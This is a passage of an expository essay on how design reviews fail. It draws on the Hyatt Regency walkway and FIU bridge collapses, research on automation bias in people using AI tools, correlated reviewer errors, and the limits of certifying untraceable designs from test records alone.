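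The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and steel rods held both up from the roof. Hollow steel beams ran across the underside of each walkway. The rods passed through holes in these beams, and each beam rested on a nut and washer. In the approved drawings, one continuous rod went through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam. According to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* (The Engineer, 2006), the steel fabricator wanted to avoid threading the entire rod, so it used two shorter ones instead. The upper rod now held the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod hung from that beam instead of from the roof.

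Two people hanging from the same rope each hold only their own weight. If the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same load as before, but the upper person's grip has to hold them both. The fourth-floor beam was like the upper person. With two rods instead of one, the nut under the beam supported two walkways rather than one.

Marshall and colleagues report that each walkway put a design load of about 20.3 kips (thousands of pounds) on a connection. Under the steel rules behind the city's building code, a connection had to be able to take at least 1.67 times its design load before it failed. The investigators built copies of the beams and loaded them until they broke.

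| Fourth-floor connection | One rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Strength the code implied | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Strength estimated from tests | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Share of the implied strength | 60% | 27% |

The original detail therefore already violated the building code, with about 60% of the required strength. Doubling the load on such a connection reduces that to about 30%, and the connections in the hotel were slightly weaker than that. The weight of the empty walkways alone loaded them nearly to their limit. On the night of the dance, no more than 63 people were on the two walkways, and the load on any connection was at most 21.4 kips, about half the design load required by the code.

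With one rod, the walkways would have survived that evening. The safety margin would have hidden the original mistake, perhaps for the life of the building, because a capacity of 20.5 kips is just enough for the full design load. So the fact that a structure stands is weak evidence that somebody checked it properly.

### Forty-two drawings in ten days

The change appeared in the shop drawings before anyone cut the steel. A fabricator prepares these drawings from the engineer's design to show the workshop exactly what to make. The Engineer records that the structural engineering firm, G.C.E., received 42 shop drawings on February 16, 1979, including the two that showed the new rods, and returned them on February 26 with its review stamp. The contractor and the architect also stamped them.

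None of these stamps meant that anyone had calculated the connection's strength. Bernhardt (2016), in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, explains that engineers in Kansas City customarily left the design of typical steel connections to the fabricator. But this connection was not typical. The fabricator passed its unfinished drawings to an outside firm, which saw the connection on them and assumed that someone had designed it. At G.C.E., the engineer and the designer who knew the background had left early in the project.

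Accounts still differ on how the firm came to accept the second rod. The fabricator testified that it had telephoned for approval, and G.C.E. denied receiving the call. In the chronology Bernhardt follows, the project manager agreed conditionally and the firm asked for a formal request, which never came. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* describes the engineer Daniel Duncan vouching for the change without doing the work he later admitted was needed to confirm it. Neither he nor his superior, Jack Gillum, reviewed the drawings. A technician checked sizes and materials, although the firm's policy required more for connections with no backup.

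The technician did ask about the strength of the steel in the rods, which was close to the problem. The project manager answered from memory. Bernhardt thinks the manager might have noticed the deficient design if he had given the question his full attention.

Other reviewers focused on other matters. Marshall and colleagues obtained notes from the city's design review, which are about how long the walkway steel would last in a fire. As a result of that review, the builders encased the steel in plasterboard. An inspection agency came to check bolted connections in August 1979, but its report described the hanging walkways as inaccessible.

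On October 14, 1979, more than 2,700 square feet of the lobby roof fell during construction because a connection had failed. The owner hired an outside firm to find the cause, but its contract did not require it to check anything else. G.C.E. promised to check every steel connection in the structure, not just those in the roof, and later assured the owner and architect that the whole atrium was safe. During G.C.E.'s internal check of the roof, someone again asked about the steel in the hanger rods, and again nobody followed up. The architect's log for October 30 records that workers were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team inspecting the atrium connections. It is unclear what the inspectors said. The hotel opened the following July.

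### The joint that was not in the budget

Nobody at the Hyatt clearly had the job of checking the connection, but the pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami had a reviewer assigned to check its design independently. On March 15, 2018, during construction, the bridge's 174-foot main span fell onto cars stopped on the road below, killing one worker and five people in the cars.

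The bridge was unusual. A single row of concrete diagonals down the middle connected the walking deck to a concrete canopy, so the failure of one joint could bring down the span. The collapse began at the north end, where the last diagonal met the deck. The diagonal leaned against the deck like a ladder, and its foot tried to slide outward. NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the sliding force was nearly twice what the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had calculated. FIGG had also overestimated the joint's resistance. The formula in the design code is

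V = c·A + μ(S·f + P)

where V is the force at which the joint slides, A its area, c a factor for how well the two concrete surfaces stick, μ the friction between them, S the area of steel crossing the joint, f the strength of that steel, and P the force pressing the surfaces together. FIGG took c as 0 and μ as 1, which leaves V = S·f + P. Much of P comes from the weight of the bridge. Engineers usually multiply weight by 1.25 to be safe, since more weight normally makes things worse. But here weight presses the joint together, so multiplying it by 1.25 made the joint look stronger than it was. FIGG used 1.25. Federal engineers who checked the calculation after the collapse used 1.0, and they recommend 0.9.

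A competent reviewer who looked at the right page could have found this flaw in an afternoon. FIGG's own results also contained a clue. One of its computer models gave larger forces at the ends of the span, but the firm designed every joint from the other models.

Florida required an independent check because the design was so new. The state's manual called for a "comprehensive, thorough independent verification" using different software, but did not specifically mention joints. FIGG had planned to give the work to another of its own offices until the state insisted on an outside firm. Louis Berger bid $110,000 for a scope that included the connections, while two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then cut its price to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven, and both FIGG and Louis Berger confirmed that the scope had not changed.

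In practice the scope did change. Louis Berger modeled the finished bridge and checked the forces in its members, but it did not check the joints or the stages of construction. The bridge fell during one of those stages. The engineer who did the work told investigators that he had suggested analyzing the joints, but that he and FIGG had not agreed on the time and money for it. His firm still certified that the plans had passed an independent review and met state and federal requirements. In 2013 the state had turned down Louis Berger's application to qualify for this type of work, but its website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and neither FIGG nor the state checked further.

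The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the manual had required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint. That seems right, but the Louis Berger engineer already knew that he should look at the joints, so the rule would mainly have made it harder to sell a review that left them out.

### Nineteen days of cracks

The bridge also showed plenty of warning signs. On February 24, as workers removed the temporary supports and the span began to carry its own weight, they heard a loud crack and found damage at the joint, which grew over the next 19 days. Engineers often accept cracks up to about 0.016 inches wide in reinforced concrete. Before the collapse, people on site had documented cracks over half an inch wide, more than 40 times that limit.

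Everyone involved knew about the cracks. The contractor, MCM, sent photographs to FIGG on March 12, described some of the cracks as rather large and said they were of concern. FIGG replied the next morning that it did not see a safety issue, and repeated this that afternoon. It proposed retightening two steel rods inside the diagonal, which workers had loosened after moving the span into place. The cracks had been smaller while the rods were tight, so FIGG reasoned that tightening them would restore the earlier condition.

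But the joint had already broken and shifted. The diagonal lay at about 32 degrees to the deck, so a tension T in a rod pressed the joint together with T·sin 32°, or 0.53T, and pushed it outward with T·cos 32°, or 0.85T. For each pound of force pressing the joint together, the repair added 1.6 pounds to the force tearing it apart.

The company that supplied the crew for the tightening told MCM that FIGG's engineer needed to analyze the bridge before anyone did more work on it. MCM replied that FIGG had already evaluated the cracks and confirmed that they were not a safety concern. On the morning of March 15, FIGG's lead engineer looked at the cracks and said in a meeting that they looked more significant than in the photographs, but he still presented them as no safety concern. The firm that inspected construction for the university asked for a review of the repair plan, including an outside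 review, before work went ahead. FIGG had not sought an outside review because it did not regard the tightening as a change to the design. The span fell that afternoon, just after the crew had tightened the rods, with most of the traffic lanes below still open.

The state, the university and the inspection firm could together have closed the road, but none of them did. The university had no licensed engineers on its staff. *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary by a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers, stresses the importance of defining roles and responsibilities on such projects. I think any reader of the emails would agree that the difficulty was partly social, because each party could point to the design firm as an expert that had said the bridge was safe.

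### How often checking catches errors

Collapses are a biased sample of reviews, because when a review catches a fatal error, there is no collapse to investigate. To judge reviewers fairly, one would need to know what share of the errors in a design they catch, but good figures are scarce. *Error Control in Member Design* simulates the process instead of testing it in real-world experiments, which its abstract treats as impossible.

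One study modeled an engineer designing a roof beam for a steel building, including human errors and typical checks. Checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 improved reliability the most, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error. These values come from a model, so they do not show that real reviewers catch 60 to 90% of errors.

*Checking Models in Structural Design* comes closer to a measurement. Its data on self-checking come from engineering students who reassessed their exam answers, and its data on independent checks and broader overviews come from a survey of practicing engineers. The researchers describe the data as limited and the results as preliminary, and a student rechecking an exam is doing a different task from a firm reviewing 42 drawings.

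Other research covers how engineers find errors but does not count the ones they miss. *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (2020) sorts the strategies of 35 interviewed engineers into eight categories. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2006), which also draws on interviews with 35 engineers, points out that design standards do not account for human error and leave designers to control it.

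The encouraging result about two checks depends on their being separate. If efficiency means the share of errors that a check catches, and each of n checks catches a share e regardless of what the others caught, then the share of errors that survives is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each check catches 60% of errors (e = 0.6), two checks let 16% through and three let through about 6%. Three parties stamped the Hyatt drawings, but if none of them calculated the strength of a connection, e was zero for that error, and more reviews of the same kind would also have missed it. Suppose 10% of errors lie in places where no reviewer looks. Two checks at 0.6 then miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24% of all errors, and further checks cannot bring the figure below 10%. Repeating a computer analysis has the same limit when the analysis itself is wrong, as it was for the Sleipner A oil platform.

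The 80% in the earlier calculation is therefore a guess that nobody has confirmed for real reviews. It is probably reasonable for errors that reviewers have the time, money and a clear duty to look for, and much too high for other errors.

### What changes when nobody can follow the design

Much of what went wrong in Kansas City and Miami had little to do with how well reviewers understood the designs. A reviewer who runs out of money stops early whether or not they understand the design. A company can deal with this by naming one person who must calculate each critical part, and by rejecting any certificate that does not list what the reviewer left out. Untraceable designs need these measures as much as ordinary ones do, and perhaps more, because an AI designer cannot be held accountable as Duncan and Gillum were when they lost their Missouri licenses.

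Reviewers have more trouble choosing what to check when they don't understand the design. The Louis Berger engineer didn't check the joints, but he knew they mattered, so a contract that required him to check them could have fixed the problem. Nobody could write such a contract for an untraceable design, because nobody knows which parts a reviewer can safely skip. A reviewer who followed the wiring of Thompson's evolved circuit would have skipped the unconnected cells, some of which turned out to be essential.

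Reviewers would also find it harder to question the approval of an untraceable design. Anyone who doubted the stamp on the Hyatt drawings could have worked out the doubled load with a short hand calculation. To check such a design, a doubter would have to repeat the tests or the simulation, and most people would probably accept the stamp instead.

The effect on how people respond to warning signs is less certain. FIGG's reassurances carried weight because it had designed the bridge and was expected to understand it. If nobody claims to understand a design, nobody can explain away its cracks with the same authority, and people might stop work sooner. NTSB recommended requiring those responsible to close the bridge and the road below it, and to support the full weight of the span, when structural cracks first appear during construction. This rule can be followed without diagnosing the cracks.

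To apply such a rule, someone still has to recognize a structural crack. Engineers know what a harmless crack in concrete looks like because they have seen many. With a new kind of object, they would have to decide what to measure and how much change is too much before seeing one fail.

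## How does trust in automated tools weaken a review?

The people who approved the Hyatt walkways and the Miami bridge trusted one another's work. Reviewers also trust software, and they will probably rely on it more as designs get harder to follow. Suppose a manufacturer gives its reviewers a program that scans a new water heater and lists the hazards it finds. If the program has no check for water that stands warm overnight, the list won't include bacteria, and a reviewer who sees a clean list may never think of them. This is an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice from the tool. The program might report that the heater doesn't need a mixing valve, and the reviewer might delete the valve even though the outlet temperatures on the next page show that it is needed.

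Both errors come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a tool's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link it to incorrect advice and treat missing advice as a separate problem.

A reviewer can compare wrong advice with the evidence. But when a hazard is missing from a program's list, the reviewer often can't tell whether the program checked for it and found nothing or has no such check. Omission errors are therefore the bigger worry for unspecified hazards, which no test in the project covers.

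### A helpful assistant that sometimes fails

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on trust in automation in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it as a warning about modern cockpits. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a moving target centered with a joystick, watching four gauges and pressing a button at certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the other instruments were always right.

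The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other events, the aid gave instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of them (about 65%).

The students did this even though they did not think especially highly of the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Errors were more common among students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Warning people that a tool is fallible may therefore have little effect once they see watching as the tool's job.

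Students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so a company that looked only at total accuracy would keep it. The harm was concentrated in the few events where the aid failed, and hazards that a reviewer had not specified would also be among the cases where an automated tool fails.

In their review of the earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain such results by how people divide their attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They look where it seems most useful, and a tool that has worked well all week doesn't seem to need watching. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals.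 They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

On this account, workload matters a great deal. A reviewer with 42 drawings to check in ten days, as at the Hyatt, would have good reason to start with those the software had flagged, and might never reach the others.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

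Experiments with professionals are more informative than those with students in a simulator, who have little at stake. In a mammography study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

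| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The study used a simulated AI that erred in 30% of cases, and a real product with that error rate might not stay in use for long. The study is therefore better evidence of how experts take advice than of how often hospitals make such mistakes.

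Later experiments support this, though some found much smaller effects. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without help. In pathology, however, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias at a rate of about 7%, and AI generally improved the participants' performance. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, possibly because there were too few cases to reveal a difference.

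*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants first made an identification and then saw advice, some of which contradicted them. They switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are not directly comparable with the mammography figures because the West Point study counted only changes of mind. Dratsch's team counted every wrong rating that followed a wrong suggestion, including mistakes the radiologists might have made anyway.

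The choice of participants also affects whether a study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine had used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence had used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to check. That may be true of online workers, but it does not explain the bias among the radiologists, who were experts at a familiar task.

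Part of the effect may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by humans and labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. In Miami, too, several parties accepted FIGG's assurance about the cracks because it came from the expert.

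Professionals can also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. So a company that simply teaches its reviewers to distrust their tools could miss some hazards that the tools would have found.

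### Engineers, and what happens when the work doubles

Hardly anyone has run experiments on how trust in automated tools affects engineers who review physical designs. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and aviation, and it is unclear how well those findings apply to engineering. A radiologist makes many similar judgments in a day and can learn what a mistake looks like. An engineer might spend several months reviewing one unfamiliar machine, with more time to check but less sense of what is normal.

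In *Academia x Industry*, a position paper on chip design, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that designers sometimes can't explain why an AI's solution works. They also see many cases in which AI generated both the design and its tests, jobs that engineers have traditionally kept separate. If the same misunderstanding shapes both, the faulty design will pass its tests. Lee and colleagues did not run an experiment, so they can't say how often this happens.

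The best data on reviewers' workload come from software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 of these changes by 802 developers.

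| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times what it had been. The total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many changes a month had no human review.

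He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate declined slightly, though they describe it as essentially flat, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one also fell slightly. But neither measure is strong evidence of how well people reviewed. A careless reviewer merges nearly everything, and nobody reverses a change until somebody notices a problem with it. The researchers also warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

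Human review became thinner and nothing obvious broke, at least in the short term. Whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the faults is unknown, because nobody knows how many faults there were. Reviewers who approved changes without comment may have trusted the AI review, but they may also have been short of time or seen nothing to object to, so their silence doesn't prove automation bias. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, they found that those labeled as AI-written attracted about 9% more human comments, which is hard to reconcile with blind trust.

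Software is also relatively easy to fix. Lee and colleagues point out that developers can patch a program after release, while correcting a chip is exceptionally expensive. In this respect, a water heater installed in someone's bathroom is more like a chip than a program.

### When a second reviewer adds little

A company worried about all this might add a second reviewer. Two reviewers who each miss one hazard in five jointly miss one in 25, but only if their errors are independent. If each misses a share m of the hazards and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

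m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

With m at 0.2, this gives 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when ρ is 0.5, and 20% when ρ is 1, at which point the second reviewer contributes nothing.

Reviewers can have correlated errors without ever speaking to each other, simply by using the same tool. Suppose the hazard program flags three quarters of the hazards in a design. Each reviewer misses 5% of the flagged hazards and 65% of the others, which is still 20% overall. These numbers are invented, though the radiologists' results suggest that such a gap is possible. The share that both reviewers miss is then

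0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.65² ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. Nearly all of these are hazards that the program did not flag. A third reviewer with the same program would bring the figure down to about 7%, whereas three independent reviewers would miss less than 1%.

The second reviewer would help more by working without the program. If that person misses one hazard in five whether or not the program flags it, the pair is back to missing one in 25. Even an unaided reviewer who missed half of all hazards would help slightly more than another user of the program. The advantage shrinks if people also struggle to see the hazards that the program misses, which seems likely for untraceable designs.

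In another experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in crews of two. The crews made about as many errors of both kinds as the people flying alone. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they could not give the instruments their full attention, but a second reviewer in a busy company can rarely give a design full attention either. People may also try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites earlier research in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

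Evidence from scientific peer review seems more hopeful, but it doesn't show how often reviewers miss the same error, which is what matters for safety. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The criticisms of two human reviewers overlapped by only 3.4%, compared with 20.9% for AI reviewers. Different people evidently notice different things, which is a good reason to ask more than one. But these figures cover only criticisms that somebody made, and two reviewers with entirely different complaints can still overlook the same fatal error.

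### Which countermeasures work

Telling people to check an automated aid's instructions has little effect. In the experiment with crews, Skitka told one group that they could verify the instructions and another that they must. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction. Neither the order nor the prompt made a significant difference. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. This training reduced commission errors, but the group still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. The training had no significant effect on omission errors.

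Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to remain aware of that bias. If reviewers respond as Skitka's students did, this awareness will help them question wrong advice but will not help them notice what a tool has left out.

Companies could also require reviewers to justify their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried something similar in airline-style cockpits by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots were likely to remember expected signals that had never appeared. A reviewer who writes a justification afterward could likewise describe, in good faith,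 a check that never took place, so requiring the measurements and calculations themselves would be safer.

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before seeing the tool's answer. Participants in the West Point study did this, and few switched to a wrong answer. But the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether the order was the reason. It still seems worth doing, because reviewers have to search for hazards before a clean list from the tool can reassure them. The company can also count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the tool's.

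A tool could withhold its answer whenever it is uncertain, a technique called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced harm overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. That is the wrong error to increase in hazard review, so a program that withholds a warning should at least make clear that it has not cleared the design.

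Making checks easier may help more than urging reviewers to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Checking an engineering result often takes far more effort. Few reviewers would run the fuller stent simulation, which could take more than a day, just because a result looked slightly odd.

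A company could seed designs with faults and count how many its reviewers find, which would supply the catch rate that engineering lacks. If reviewers found 14 of 20, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Skitka and Dratsch also planted errors to measure people's performance, but they did not test whether the practice keeps people alert. Because a company can plant only hazards that somebody has already thought of, a good score would not show that reviewers can find unspecified ones.

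*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, even though seeing the reasons for a recommendation should help a reviewer spot a bad one. Untraceable designs make this worse because reviewers have little to compare an explanation with. A fluent explanation of why the heater is safe could convince them whether or not it was true.

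## Can a design be certified by its behavior alone?

A reviewer who can't judge an explanation of a design can still observe what the design does. She might approve a water heater because she can follow the water through it and see why nobody will get burned, or because thousands of hours of tests went well. Most engineering approvals rely on both. If she can't follow how a design works, she has only the tests, and she can learn a good deal from them about moderate risks but very little about rare ones.

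### Medicines that nobody could explain

Medicine is the main precedent for approving something without understanding how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration requires controlled studies showing that a drug works and evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to know how the drug works. The agency approved lithium for mania in 1970, and the label still describes the mechanism as unknown. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971.

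Doctors learned to manage such drugs by observation. They found that an effective dose of lithium is close to a poisonous one, so they measure the level in the patient's blood. They could discover this without knowing what lithium does in the brain.

Drug trials can also reveal harms that nobody predicted, because they include people. Participants who faint or develop a rash tell a doctor, and the investigators record the symptom whether or not anyone expected it. A comparison with people who took a placebo then suggests whether the drug was responsible. A bench test of a heat exchanger has no human participants, and a flow meter can't detect a burn. A good test record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for the exchanger than for the drug, unless the manufacturer also tests it on people, as drug companies do in successively larger phases.

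Regulators of medicines can also tolerate more harm than regulators of water heaters, because an untreated illness is dangerous too. Side effects that affect one patient in 100 may be acceptable, and a trial of practical size can measure them. Rarer harms can stay hidden for a long time. Aspirin had been in use for some eighty years when US health officials began warning parents, in the early 1980s, not to give it to children with flu or chickenpox, because researchers had linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can kill.

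### What a clean test record proves

A short calculation shows how rare a harm has to be before a test is likely to miss it. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of hurting someone. The chance that nobody gets hurt is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

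(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular reaction, the investigators can be 95% confident that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will have it. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would be absent from about three out of four such trials. Similarly, if a machine runs for T hours without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour.

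If a manufacturer runs 1,000 water heaters for a year and nobody gets scalded, the upper bound on the scald rate is three per 1,000 heaters a year. With a million heaters in people's homes, that would allow up to 3,000 scalds a year.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. A laboratory that runs every heater at full flow does not learn how the heaters behave when a household turns the tap down by a quarter. The bound covers only failures that someone is able to notice. If the laboratory never checks the water for dissolved metal, its record will show no contamination, however much metal the water contains.

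### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators ask for failure rates far lower than a drug trial could measure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes one acceptable way to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. It classifies each failure condition by how badly it could affect the airplane and the people in or near it. The worse the effect, the less often the failure may happen.

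| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

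The last figure is partly a convention. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the supersonic airliner Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of the airplane's systems, which gave a combined target of one per ten million hours for such accidents. Analyzing every hazard and adding up the probabilities proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, allowing each one per billion hours.

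Reviewers could not count the failure conditions in an untraceable design, so they could not be very confident in any assumption about how many it has. If it had 10,000, each could meet a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours, yet together they could cause one every 100,000 hours on average.

Fail-safe design is a stricter rule that takes precedence over the probability targets. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and must ensure that the failure wouldn't be catastrophic. They add backups, keep systems apart so that one can't damage another, and leave safety margins for conditions they didn't foresee. The FAA also says that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

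Backups are also what allow engineers to claim such low rates without flying for a billion hours. Suppose a control system has two independent channels, either of which can fly the airplane, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. On a five-hour flight, the chance that both fail is

(5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

or one in two billion per flight hour. Testing one channel to that level takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies can complete in four months. The rest of the claim comes from multiplication.

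The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. If 1% of failures affect both at once, say because the channels share a power supply, the airplane loses control about once in ten million hours, 100 times the limit. Engineers use their knowledge of how the system works to justify assuming independence. They can show that the channels have separate wiring, different sensors and no common source of heat.

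The fail-safe rule is a serious problem for untraceable designs, because the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. In Thompson's evolved circuit, some cells affected others without being wired to them. If an airplane's control system were like that, its manufacturer could not show that a fault in one part would not affect the backup. The FAA would then count the loss of both as a single failure, and because that failure would bring down the airplane, the design would break the rule regardless of its test record.

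Engineers could try to make up for not understanding a design by disabling each part in turn and watching what happens. That would be feasible for 1,000 parts, but some backups matter only after another part has failed unnoticed, so engineers would also have to test the 499,500 possible pairs. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the new guidance, is largely about such hidden failures. Where a hidden failure and a second failure would together be catastrophic, the manufacturer must now limit the probability that the hidden one is present. The guidance sets that limit at about one in 1,000. Mechanics usually keep the probability low by inspecting the part regularly, but with an untraceable design they may not know which part to inspect.

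Under the guidance, a simple, conventional system may need only experienced judgment and a good service record. A system is conventional when its function, technology and use closely match those of approved systems in common use. The guidance also allows for complex systems, whose operation or failures are hard to comprehend "without the aid of analytical methods". This definition implies that analysis will make the system comprehensible, and the guidance has no category for a system that remains incomprehensible after the analysis.

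### Three billion hours

To certify a catastrophic failure rate by testing alone, a manufacturer would need to satisfy 3/T = 10⁻⁹, which means three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of operation, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. One failure would raise the required time to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the engineers changed the design to fix it, they would arguably have to start again.

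Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that engineers can't avoid the long testing by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the computers vote on the answer. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one for a reasonable time and multiply the failure probabilities, as they do with hardware. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 such versions on a million inputs in 1986, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli added that measuring the correlation doesn't solve the problem, because showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours takes about as much testing as the voting method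 was supposed to save.

The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. Suppose an observer starts out with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

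t / (t + s)

The chance that a system will run without failure for as long again as it already has is one half, so an observer who has seen it run for a year without trouble should give even odds that it will do so for another year. If the test lasted 100,000 hours and the fleet will fly ten million hours, the chance that the fleet never has a failure is about 1%.

In practice, engineers have some idea of the failure rate before they test, because they know how the system works, who built it and how earlier versions performed. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this, but pointed out that a test of feasible length adds so little confidence that anyone who is extremely confident afterward must have been nearly as confident beforehand. That initial confidence may be reasonable for a conventional design, but much of its usual basis is missing for an untraceable one.

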